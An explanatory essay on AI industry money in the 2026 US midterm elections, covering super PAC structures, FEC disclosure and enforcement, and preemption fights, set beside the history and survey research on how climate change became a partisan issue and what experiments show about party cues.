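# AI industry money in US elections and the partisan coding of AI risk

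## How election money works and what it means for a risk to be coded by party

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry became a major source of money in American elections during the campaign for the November 2026 midterm congressional elections. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on political money, counted over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups with ties to the industry (*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). Two rival networks collect the donations. Leading the Future wants a single national AI rulebook and few new duties on developers. Public First, whose nonprofit took $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and opposes stripping states of their powers.

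During the same period, people have also disputed whether the dangers those safeguards are meant to address exist at all. Some officials and investors dismiss people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe as "doomers", a mostly pejorative label. Republicans and Democrats could split over whether AI is dangerous, as they did over climate change. The election money might be one cause of that split, or it might have little to do with it.

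### What the courts allowed in 2010

A super PAC is a US political action committee (PAC) that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. An ordinary PAC can give to candidates, within limits. Super PACs mostly pay for independent expenditures, meaning money spent urging a vote for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Two court rulings issued nine weeks apart made super PACs possible.

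Before 2010, federal law barred corporations and unions from using their own treasuries to urge the election or defeat of a federal candidate. It also barred them from paying for broadcast, cable or satellite messages that named a candidate shortly before an election. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free to viewers just before the 2008 Democratic primaries. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, the Supreme Court chose to consider the whole ban rather than rule on the film alone, and struck the ban down on January 21, 2010.

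The Court's reasoning in *Citizens United* focused on corruption. Congress may limit gifts to candidates because a gift can buy a promise. Spending made independently of a candidate is less likely to involve such a bargain, and the Court concluded that it does not cause corruption or the appearance of it. The Court also rejected an older argument that fortunes built up through the corporate form distort public debate. It left in place the ban on corporations giving directly to candidates, as well as the disclosure rules. Eight of the nine justices joined the part of the ruling on disclosure, according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*.

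*Citizens United* dealt with spending and left open how much a donor could give to a group that spends. SpeechNow, an association of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent expenditures, had asked the FEC about this in November 2007. According to the FEC's history of the case, the commission had only two of the four members it needed to reply, so SpeechNow sued. A district court sided with the government. It found that nominally independent groups with close party ties were well placed to sell access, and that wealthy donors could hide behind misleading committee names. In March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. It reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a donation to a group that does nothing else. The court struck down the $5,000 cap on such donations but left in place the duty to register and report.

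SpeechNow had asked to take money only from individuals. The FEC now also lets such committees accept unlimited sums from corporations, labor unions and other PACs, as it explains in *Registering as a Super PAC*.

Everything in this chain depends on the spending being independent, and the FEC has loosened that condition. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) describes an FEC decision that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing to persuade voters. Another decision lets campaigns coordinate with super PACs on text messages asking for donations. Coordination is therefore no longer banned entirely, though a super PAC still may not plan a television advertisement with a candidate.

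### How the parts of a network fit together

An industry that wants allies in both parties has trouble working through a single committee, because Republican and Democratic primary voters respond to different messages and a committee associated with one party is an awkward sponsor in the other's races. Leading the Future therefore collects the large donations and passes money to two affiliates, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Super PACs may give to each other without limit. Axios, in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), reported that the lead committee moved $10 million to each affiliate in the second quarter of 2026 and still had $31.5 million in hand.

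The remaining part is a nonprofit, usually a 501(c)(4), named after the section of the tax code that covers it. It can run issue campaigns, lobby and do some election work, and it generally doesn't have to disclose its donors. People call it a dark money group when it pays for political messages without naming its donors. Leading the Future's nonprofit is Build American AI, which received $5 million from the lead super PAC in 2025, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Public First centers on a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs.

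Splitting a network this way legitimately lets each committee specialize, but it also means a voter who sees an advertisement from Think Big must trace the money back at least one step to learn who paid. The research site Citation Needed argues that the layers obscure the original source of the funds. This seems to me partly overstated for transfers between super PACs, because both ends appear in public filings, where a reporter can trace them, though few voters will.

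### What the public learns, and when

Independent expenditures become public quickly. A group that is not a political committee, such as a nonprofit, must report within 48 hours if it spends $10,000 or more on them in a given election, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the companion page, *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. For the election of November 3, 2026, the 24-hour deadline applied from October 15. A notice in the Federal Register (2002) shows that the 24-hour requirement also applies to political committees, a category that includes super PACs.

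Donors' names take longer to become public. A super PAC must list everyone who gives more than $200 in a calendar year, but only in periodic reports, so the public didn't learn until July what Leading the Future had done between April and June. *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (CBS News, 2026) described "pop-up" super PACs that form and spend late in a race. If a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit, but the people behind the nonprofit can stay unnamed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out. Nonprofits that buy candidate advertisements themselves must disclose more than they once did, because a court decision, *CREW v. FEC*, changed some of their duties, according to FEC guidance.

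Super PACs' spending can also be opaque. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint against Think Big and American Mission. The complaint alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total that year, to two Delaware corporations whose official locations were mail centers, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The FEC has not been able to test the allegation.

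The commission needs four of its six members to open an investigation, impose a fine or write a rule, and it has had fewer than four since the spring of 2025. CBS News found that the commission's backlog of enforcement cases doubled in a year, from 154 to 307. *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the vacancies reached 19 months in December 2026, the longest such stretch in half a century. Staff still publish the filings. Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service that the law remains in force, that a restored commission could enforce it, and that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. But a campaign considering a legally doubtful tactic in 2026 had little reason to fear a fine before the election.

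### Preemption, the main policy prize

Preemption means that a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, called a floor, or a maximum that they may not, called a ceiling. The AI dispute is mostly about ceilings. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, its founders complained of a "patchwork of regulation", according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). The network wants one federal framework in place of differing state rules.

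There is a reasonable case for a federal law that overrides state AI laws. A developer usually releases the same model to the whole country, and complying with fifty sets of rules costs money that a small company may not have. A large state with strict rules can also in effect set policy for people who never voted for its legislature. The case against is that states often act on a new technology before Congress does. A weak federal law that barred stricter state rules would remove the states' protections and replace them with little. It would also stop states from trying out rules that Congress might later copy.

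Preemption therefore does not have to mean deregulation, since a strict federal law could also override state laws. Some people who oppose a weak national standard would accept a strong one. Preemption is valuable to an industry because a single act of Congress can settle what would otherwise take separate fights in fifty state capitals. Undoing it takes another act of Congress, so a handful of House and Senate seats matter a great deal to the industry.

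### Disagreeing about policy, about danger and about whom to believe

Suppose two senators both think that a future AI system could help someone build a biological weapon. One wants the government to license such systems before release, and the other wants to leave testing to the companies and let victims sue. They disagree about policy, which parties exist partly to argue about. Now suppose that one of the senators thinks no such system is coming. They then disagree about a fact, or at least a forecast, and better evidence might resolve that disagreement, but a compromise on licensing would not.

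Evidence helps only if people accept it. A voter may reject a test result because the other party set up the government institute that ran the test, or because an AI company that would gain from regulation published it. Some of this distrust is sensible, because a commercial stake can bias what a company publishes. The distrust becomes partisan when the voter would have believed the same result from the same kind of source on his or her own side.

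Polls and politicians' speeches often don't distinguish between these disagreements. When a poll asks whether the government should regulate AI more, people's answers reflect their views about government as well as AI. A Republican who answers no may be as worried about AI as a Democrat who answers yes.

Partisan coding happens when people come to see a position on an issue as the mark of one party. It works largely through party cues, which are signals of where a party's leaders stand that people use to form their own views. Hardly anyone has time to read the technical literature on AI, so following a politician whose judgment has proved sound on other issues is a fair shortcut. The shortcut fails when leaders took their position for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI.

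One measure of the result is the partisan gap, which is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, in percentage points. Suppose a survey asks 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first year, 52% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans say yes, a gap of 3 points. Two years later the figures are 75% and 55%, a gap of 20. Worry has grown in both parties while the gap between them has widened, so headlines about "polarization" and "rising concern" would both be correct. With samples of this size, chance alone can shift a single gap by about 7 points either way, and the change in the gap between two surveys by about 10. The first year's 3-point gap could therefore be noise, but the 17-point increase probably is not.

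Even a real gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers does not show what caused it. The two groups differ in age, education, religion and trust in business, and any of these differences could produce the gap even if party leaders said nothing. Showing that a risk is coded by party requires evidence that people changed their views after receiving party cues, or that they judge a claim differently when it carries a party label.

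### Why agreement matters for a danger like AI

To correct a danger, a society has to notice it, agree that it exists and act before it is too late. Partisan coding makes agreement harder. Even when researchers have noticed a problem and the government has the means to deal with it, nothing may happen because half the legislature regards the warning as the other side's talking point. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to reach a final vote, which in practice means they need support from both parties.

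AI may be more exposed to this than many hazards. People caught in a flood can see it, but most voters can't check for themselves whether an AI system would deceive its operators or help with a weapon. They depend on reports from companies, government testers and academics, and on their trust in those people. If the worst outcomes are possible, waiting until they are obvious to everyone may also mean acting too late.

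Party conflict can be useful because an issue with a party behind it gets hearings, airtime and money, while one that everybody vaguely agrees about can be ignored for years. Agreement also isn't good if the alarm is mistaken, so people who think the risk is exaggerated will see one party's opposition as a useful check. The harm comes when people decide whether the danger is real by looking at who is worried about it.

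### Two routes from money to policy

Money can change who holds office. A super PAC helps one candidate win or another lose, and the new member votes differently from the one who would otherwise have held the seat. Spending reports and election results provide visible evidence of this, but it is easy to misread. A group that backs likely winners will have a high win rate even if its advertisements persuaded nobody. Judging the money's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe in a single race. In July 2026 Axios judged that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

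Money can also change what officeholders are willing to say. A legislator who watches a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide to drop an AI bill, or not to write one. The group need not spend anything in that legislator's district, since a large unspent balance may be enough to deter them. This effect is much harder to document than a lost election because it consists of things legislators don't say or do. Evidence could include bills that lost sponsors, members who changed position after a threat, or private accounts of why they kept quiet. The Campaign Legal Center asserts that outside spending decides both who can run and what winners then support. The claim is plausible, but the Center takes a side in the debate over campaign finance, and each case needs its own evidence.

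Neither route requires anyone to break the law. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ended limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. It repeated that the only legitimate ground for restricting campaign finance is preventing corruption, in the narrow sense of money in exchange for official action. That definition does not cover a legislator who stays silent out of fear, because no exchange has taken place. The Court had already rejected "undue influence" as a ground, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026).

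Candidates face pressure from voters and advocacy groups as well as donors. Axios, in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), found candidates in both parties caught between well-funded AI groups and voters increasingly worried about the technology. That spring, advocacy organizations urged a group of Democrats in writing to refuse Leading the Future's support. A network that funds both parties has an interest in keeping its cause from becoming associated with one of them. But if Democrats refused its money and Republicans kept taking it, accepting the money would itself become a party cue.

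## How climate change became a party issue in the United States

Global warming is one of the best-documented cases of Americans coming to disagree by party about whether a danger exists. The oil industry was rich and had a stake in the outcome, and the Campaign Legal Center lists "Big Oil" among the predecessors of the AI industry's political spending. In Gallup polls, the partisan gap on worrying "a great deal" about warming grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*. Few people dispute these figures, but researchers disagree about what widened the gap.

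### Small differences before Kyoto

Climate change reached the national agenda in the late 1980s and was not a partisan issue at first. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised action on the greenhouse effect during his 1988 presidential campaign. In 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty, and a Democratic Senate approved it.

The parties already differed over environmental regulation. *Climate Change Denial and Political Polarization* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011) traces organized opposition to such regulation back to the "Sagebrush Rebellion" of the 1970s, a movement in the mountain states that defended property rights against federal rules. President Reagan made one of its leaders, James Watt, his Secretary of the Interior. Before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, though, Democratic and Republican voters held similar beliefs about global warming.

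Opponents of climate policy organized well before the public divided over it. The Global Climate Coalition, formed in 1989 by oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests, lobbied against binding emissions limits and stressed the uncertainties in the science. Conservative foundations and think tanks joined in after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, according to *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011). The two sociologists see the think tanks' campaign as a reaction to global environmentalism, which conservatives took as a threat to free markets. When Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders began to attack mainstream climate research and promote a small number of dissenting scientists.

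The Kyoto Protocol was meant to bind rich countries to cut their emissions. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished it, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries from limits or seriously harmed the US economy. Senators of both parties rejected such an agreement while their voters still mostly agreed about climate change. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate.

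The issue then went quiet. BP, Ford and other large members left the Global Climate Coalition, which disbanded in 2002. Many fossil fuel companies stopped attacking the science and began to advertise their environmental credentials, with ExxonMobil as the main exception. McCright and Dunlap note that this change angered conservative activists, which suggests that the activists had motives beyond serving the industry.

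### From the Luntz memo to the Gingrich and Pelosi advertisement

George W. Bush, who had questioned the evidence for warming in the 2000 campaign, rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The following year Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, wrote a memo advising the party how to talk about the environment. He warned that voters who came to believe the science was settled would change their views on policy, and he recommended keeping scientific uncertainty at the center of the debate. He also preferred "climate change" to "global warming" because it sounded less frightening.

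The memo is good evidence of intent, because it treats doubt about a fact as a way to win an argument about policy, but it is weaker evidence of what Republicans later said. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, the political scientists who wrote the Breakthrough Institute essay, coded decades of news coverage and found that under 20% of Republican messages during Bush's presidency cast doubt on climate science.

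Some prominent Republicans still supported action on climate change. Senator John McCain sponsored bills to limit emissions, and as his party's presidential nominee in 2008 he supported a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. That spring Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, in a television advertisement that called for action on climate change. A group that Al Gore had founded paid for it. Gingrich later called the appearance one of the dumbest things he had done.

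Voters had already moved far apart by then. In March 2008, 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. A joint advertisement and two presidential nominees who favored cap and trade did not close that gap, although most Republicans in Congress were sending a different message from McCain's.

The same year, Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that the oil and chemicals magnates Charles and David Koch helped found, began asking politicians to sign a "No Climate Tax" pledge. Signers promised to oppose any climate legislation that produced a net increase in government revenue. More than 400 federal and state officeholders had signed by 2013. The pledge did not cover climate science, so a politician could accept every finding on warming and still sign it. It also gave activists a public list of who had refused.

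### The 2009 bill and Bob Inglis

Barack Obama took office in January 2009 with Democratic majorities in both chambers, and a binding limit on emissions looked likely. In June the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have set up a national cap-and-trade system, by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it, and 44 Democrats voted against it. The Senate never held a vote on a companion bill, and Democratic leaders gave up on it in July 2010.

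In *The climate lobby* (2018), the sociologist Robert Brulle measured the lobbying around this fight. He searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "greenhouse" and "cap and trade", and assigned each industry's spending to climate in proportion to the share of its reports that matched. Climate lobbying never exceeded $50 million a year between 2000 and 2006. It peaked at $362 million in 2009, when it made up more than 9% of all federal lobbying spending. It totaled $715.5 million over the two-year Congress that considered Waxman-Markey, then fell to $315.3 million in the next Congress, after Republicans had taken the House.

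Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina, a conservative Republican, won only about 29% of the vote in a June 2010 primary runoff and lost his seat to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor. Inglis had voted against Waxman-Markey, but he accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax that would return the money through lower payroll taxes.

Inglis has since said that his position on climate was his worst offense in the eyes of those voters, but they also objected to his support for the 2008 bank bailout and his opposition to sending more troops to Iraq in 2007. It was also a bad year for incumbents whom the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, regarded as soft. His defeat had several possible causes, so it doesn't show that climate lost him the seat. But his Republican colleagues could conclude that a carbon tax was a bad risk without knowing which position had led to his defeat.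 Inglis's own plan did not protect him, even though it raised no net revenue and so arguably satisfied the wording of the No Climate Tax pledge.

McCright and Dunlap describe skepticism about climate change as a "litmus test" for Republican candidates in that year's elections. In 2015 James Inhofe, a Republican senator, carried a snowball onto the Senate floor to mock the idea of warming. A Democratic colleague replied by presenting the issue as a choice between sides, saying that one could believe every major American scientific society or "the Senator with the snowball". *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) opens with this exchange.

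### How far apart the voters moved

McCright and Dunlap used ten Gallup polls of about 1,000 adults each, taken every March from 2001 to 2010. They looked at whether people thought warming had begun, whether they thought humans were the main cause, how much they worried about it and whether they expected it to threaten their way of life. The parties moved apart on all four questions, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, race, income, religious attendance and sympathy with the environmental movement. Differences in who belongs to each party are therefore unlikely to explain all of the widening gap.

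Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) carries the series forward.

| Gallup question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects of warming have already begun | 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| | 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Human pollution is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
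| Worry "a great deal" | 2009–16 average | 49% | 15% | 34 |
| | Average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 |

In the first decade, the share of Republicans who said warming had begun fell by 20 points, while the share of Democrats who said so rose by 9. After 2010, the Republican share barely changed, and Democrats accounted for nearly all of the further growth in the gap. The comparison is rough, because Gallup may classify independents who lean toward a party differently from McCright and Dunlap, but it is a reason to distrust any explanation that covers only one party.

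Only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about global warming in March 2026, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded. The gap between the parties was above 60 points if Democrats stayed near their recent average. But the share of Republicans who think the news exaggerates warming fell from 78% in 2025 to 71%.

Democrats and Republicans are now about as divided over climate policy as they are over the facts of climate change. In a March 2026 Pew poll of 3,524 adults, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, Insurance Journal reported in *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). That gap has not dropped below 51 points in the decade Pew has asked the question.

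### More education, wider gap

McCright and Dunlap found that Democrats and Republicans with college degrees were further apart on warming than those without, even though better-educated people are more likely to have come across the evidence. Over all ten years combined, 79% of Democrats with a degree said that warming had begun, compared with 45% of Republicans with one. Among people without a degree, the figures were 59% and 40%.

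Among Democrats, belief was higher for those who said they understood the issue very well (79%) than for those who said they understood it less well (62%). Among Republicans, it was lower for those who said they understood the issue very well (37%, compared with 44%).

McCright and Dunlap explain this with party cues. People who follow an issue closely hear more about it, but mostly from the politicians and news outlets they already trust. If those sources disagree, the most attentive people in each party end up furthest apart. This is a good explanation, but their data can't confirm it because Gallup did not record what people had read or watched. The data also rely on people's own reports of how well they understand the issue, which measure confidence. A Republican who had looked into the question and rejected the mainstream view would report understanding it, and so would one who had only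 listened to talk radio.

Each poll also questioned a new set of people, so some of the change could come from voters switching parties rather than changing their minds about the climate, as when a skeptical Democrat becomes a Republican. Political scientists call this sorting, and McCright and Dunlap think it explains part of the trend.

### What researchers have measured about the money

Brulle's lobbying study covers more than $2 billion spent from 2000 to 2016. Electric utilities spent the most, at $554 million, followed by fossil fuel companies at $370 million and transportation companies at $252 million. Together with the big business associations, these industries outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

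That ratio is easy to misuse because Brulle did not sort the spending by which side it supported. Utilities that burned a lot of natural gas expected to gain from Waxman-Markey and lobbied for it, while coal-heavy utilities lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to one coalition that backed a climate bill and to another that opposed it. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach interprets this as hedging by companies that preferred no law but wanted to help write any law that was coming.

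Brulle also leaves open what the lobbying achieved. Policymakers interviewed by another researcher named the lobbying as a major reason for Waxman-Markey's defeat, but the bill passed the House in the year when lobbying peaked. A study of 98 issues found that resources had few consistent effects on who won, because the status quo is so hard to change. This favors whoever wants to block a law, and most of the fossil fuel industry needed only to block one. Lobbying spending also rose when a bill looked likely and fell when it didn't, which suggests that the spending was a response to the threat of legislation.

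Lobbyists talk to officials in private, so they could not have changed voters' minds directly. Money given to think tanks and advocacy groups that addressed the public is more relevant to voters' opinions. In earlier work, Brulle found that 140 foundations gave nearly $560 million to 91 conservative organizations between 2003 and 2010, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change*. Only part of that money went to climate work, because many of the organizations also worked on taxes, schools or health care, though newspapers have sometimes treated the total as the budget for climate denial.

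In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2015), the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell expanded Brulle's list to 164 organizations and collected the 40,785 texts they had produced about climate change between 1993 and 2013. He then checked which groups had taken money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations, and 84 had, according to the campaigning website DeSmog. Using software that finds recurring themes in text, he found that the corporate-funded groups were more likely to have produced polarizing material. They also emphasized different themes over time, such as the claims that climate change is a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide is beneficial.

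A large body of evidence shows a real association between donors and the messages of the groups they funded. Donors may have shaped those messages, or they may have picked groups whose messages they already liked. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021) describes the earlier findings as correlations, and its own attempt to link particular claims to particular donors had only 14 usable observations. A related study, Farrell (2016), compared the wording of the groups' texts with news stories and political speech to see whether the groups' language had spread. Shared wording is some evidence that it had, but journalists also repeat a think tank's words when they report its claims to rebut them.

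None of this research observed a voter reading something that industry had paid for and changing his or her mind.

### Rival explanations for the split

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway gave the best-known version of the industry account in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They argue that companies and conservative think tanks manufactured doubt about the science, and that journalists spread it by giving both sides equal space. Plenty of evidence supports the claim about companies and think tanks. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* (2024), a review of the research, reports that major oil and coal companies spread misleading claims for decades through trade associations and front groups. It also cites a count of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that were skeptical of environmental problems, 130 of which had ties to conservative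 think tanks.

Merkley and Stecula dispute the second half of the industry account, that doubt in the news drove the partisan gap. In the coverage they studied, from 1984 to 2014, people and groups who denied the science appeared in no more than a quarter of articles. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% of coverage during the Kyoto debate to about 10% by 2014. The partisan gap grew over those same years, but if doubt in the news had been driving it, it should have grown fastest when the doubt was most common. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the industry account, but less so for a version that relies on partisan media, since Merkley and Stecula also found that Fox News was far more likely than other outlets to dispute the consensus. Doubts that people picked up in the 1990s could also have lasted after such stories became less common.

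Merkley and Stecula attribute Republican skepticism about climate change to a reaction against Democrats. From 2006 on, Democratic politicians appeared in a growing share of climate stories, at times in more than half of them, and almost always urged action. Republican politicians appeared much less often and gave mixed messages. Al Gore was the most extreme case. In 2007, the year after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he featured in over half of Fox News's climate stories, and 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavorably. Merkley and Stecula matched 172 poll questions to news coverage and found that Republican skepticism tended to follow Democratic messages. They report that an experiment also supported their explanation.

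The yearly Gallup figures in McCright and Dunlap's paper only partly fit this account. In the first of these polls after Gore's film, in March 2007, 46% of Republicans said that warming had begun, up from 41% in 2005. Each poll included a few hundred Republicans, so that rise may be noise, but the figures show no sudden backlash against Gore. The share fell sharply later, from 42% in March 2008 to 32% in March 2009.

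That drop coincided with Obama's arrival and the prospect of a law, which suggests that Republicans may have disliked the remedy more than the messenger. Limits on emissions mean regulation and higher energy prices, and a treaty limits national sovereignty, so people who object to these things have a motive to doubt the problem that would justify them. McCright and Dunlap make a similar argument about conservative values and note that climate became most contentious when specific policies were under consideration. But the dislike of the remedy also needs explaining, because Republicans did not have to regard cap and trade as a Democratic idea. It was a market-based policy that an earlier Republican president had used against acid rain, and the party's own nominee supported it months before Republican belief fell.

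Belief in climate change also fell among Democrats, from 76% in 2008 to 68% in 2009, which neither a backlash against Democrats nor dislike of regulation would predict. People worried about their jobs during the recession may have had less patience for the subject.

A broader explanation is that the parties were moving apart on many issues, including climate. Since the late 1970s activists have pulled Democratic and Republican leaders apart on one issue after another, and voters have followed. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar party patterns in concern about other environmental problems. If party differences also grew over problems that did not draw the same organized denial, then a campaign against climate science can't fully explain the split over climate. But the broader explanation doesn't account for why leaders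 took the sides they did, and donors who fund activists may have helped move the leaders apart.

The money most plausibly made climate change a party issue by influencing Republican officeholders. Merkley and Stecula doubt that the denial campaign reached the public directly, but allow that it may have had an important influence on these officeholders. Voters then took their cues from them. On this account, the pledge and the threat of a primary challenge mattered more than misleading pamphlets, because they made it riskier for Republicans to support a climate law. The share of Republican messages that opposed climate science or policy passed 40% in Obama's second term, after the 2010 primaries. A proper test of this account would compare Republican officeholders who faced that pressure with similar ones who didn't, before and after it began.

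Surveys of state and local policymakers by Stecula and another researcher found broad agreement between the parties that warming exists and on what to do about it. The Republicans among them presumably share most of their national colleagues' views about markets and government, which hints that those views alone don't explain the party divide in Washington. They are much less likely to face opposition from a national donor network in a primary, though they also hear less from national party leaders and have flooded roads to repair.

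## What experiments show about party labels and evidence

Experiments can isolate the effect of a party label, which the history of climate politics cannot do because the bills before Congress, the economy and the politicians in the news all changed at the same time. Researchers randomly assign people to read versions of a message that differ only in the label, then ask everyone the same questions. With enough participants, the groups should differ on average only in what they read, so any difference in their answers comes from the label or from chance.

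### How a quarrel over policy becomes a quarrel over facts

Someone who dislikes a carbon tax has a motive to doubt the warming that would justify it. Psychologists call this solution aversion. The political scientists Bolsen and Druckman suggest in *Do Partisanship and Politicization Undermine the Impact of Scientific Consensus* that solution aversion may explain why some Republicans avoid expressing a belief in climate change.

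A party label can have the same effect on people with no opinion about the remedy. If nearly everyone they hear warning of a danger belongs to the other party, they may suspect that the warning is meant to promote that party's policies. They then discount the next warning too, even if good evidence supports it.

Merkley and Stecula's comparison of news stories with polls fits this account, since Republican skepticism tended to follow Democratic messages. That order makes it less likely that Democrats were only responding to skepticism that was already growing, but something else, such as a climate bill, could have prompted the Democratic messages and alarmed Republicans in the same few months.

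Their experiment avoids that problem because it randomly assigned almost 3,000 Americans to see different messages. Cues from Democratic politicians made Republicans more skeptical, and a cue signaling that the two parties agreed weakened the effect. This is good evidence that party cues can change what people believe about a fact. The experiment doesn't show how much of the real split those cues caused, because a survey message is much briefer than years of news coverage and people answer questions about it right away.

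### Casting doubt on a scientific consensus

In July 2014 Bolsen and Druckman randomly divided 1,329 Americans into five groups. One group went straight to the questions. Another first read about a report by 300 experts that found climate change to be "primarily due to human activities". The National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the report, and so had agencies that included oil company representatives.

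A third group read about the same report after a passage that politicized it. The researchers define politicization as stressing the uncertainty in all science to cast doubt on a consensus. The passage told readers that advocates use evidence selectively and that politics makes it hard to know whether humans are changing the climate. It also called the report "debated". The last two groups read the politicized version and a rebuttal, with one group reading the rebuttal first and the other reading it afterward.

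The researchers then asked participants whether most scientists agree that human activities are causing climate change. The figures below are the percentages who said yes, calculated from the published coefficients. "Knowledge" is a participant's score on 11 factual questions about politics, science and energy.

| | No message | Consensus message | Politicized consensus message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
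| All Democrats and Republicans | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Democrats, lower knowledge | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| Republicans, lower knowledge | 24% | 55% | 44% |
| Democrats, higher knowledge | 71% | 80% | 90% |
| Republicans, higher knowledge | 42% | 62% | 38% |

One paragraph of doubt erased nearly all of an 18-point gain. The rebuttals did not restore it. The shares in the two rebuttal groups were 59% and 55%, too close to the 53% in the group with no message to rule out chance. Bolsen and Druckman suspect their rebuttals were too weak and point to other studies in which warning people in advance did work. The figures for the four smaller groups each rest on only about 30 to 60 people, so they are much less certain than those in the top row.

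The consensus message changed participants' views of what scientists believe more than it changed their own beliefs. On a seven-point scale from entirely natural to entirely human causes, it moved the average answer by only 0.17 points, which could be chance. The average moved by about half a point among lower-knowledge participants in both parties, and by about a third of a point among higher-knowledge Democrats.

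Higher-knowledge Republicans became more likely to say that scientists agree, but no more likely to think that humans are changing the climate. The safer conclusion is that they learned what scientists think and did not adopt it. Bolsen and Druckman describe the result as evidence of a backfire, in which a message pushes people away from its conclusion, but that seems too strong. These Republicans' average belief in human-caused climate change fell by 0.35 points, which could easily be chance. The drop becomes statistically significant, by a lenient standard, only after adjusting for whether people thought scientists agree, which the message itself had changed.

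The consensus message also had no detectable direct effect on support for climate policy in any group. People who thought humans cause climate change favored stronger policy, but the researchers did not assign that belief at random, so the link may reflect other differences between people.

This experiment tested the general claim that politics has contaminated the science, rather than a party label, because the politicizing passage did not come from a Democrat or a Republican. That claim alone cancelled the message's effect for most people, though a reader who has just learned that advocates pick their evidence has some reason to be cautious.

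### Better reasoners, further apart

McCright and Dunlap found a wider party gap among people who felt well informed, but they relied on those people's own ratings of their understanding. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested ability directly. They gave 1,540 American adults true-or-false questions about physics and biology, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 mathematical word problems to measure numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantities. Participants also rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10.

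The researchers grouped people by cultural outlook rather than by party. "Hierarchical individualists" respect social rank and dislike collective interference in people's decisions. "Egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more attention to shared needs. The average member of each group was an independent, leaning Republican in the first group and Democratic in the second. The groups' mean ratings of climate risk were 3.15 and 7.4, respectively, a larger difference than political orientation alone would predict.

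People who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy worried very slightly less about climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if people dismissed it because they couldn't follow the science. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the study, reported that people who were less concerned about the climate got an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions right, and people who were more concerned got 12.3.

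This near-zero average combines two opposite patterns. Higher scores went with more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and less concern among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The highest-scoring members of the two groups therefore disagreed the most, as they also did about nuclear power.

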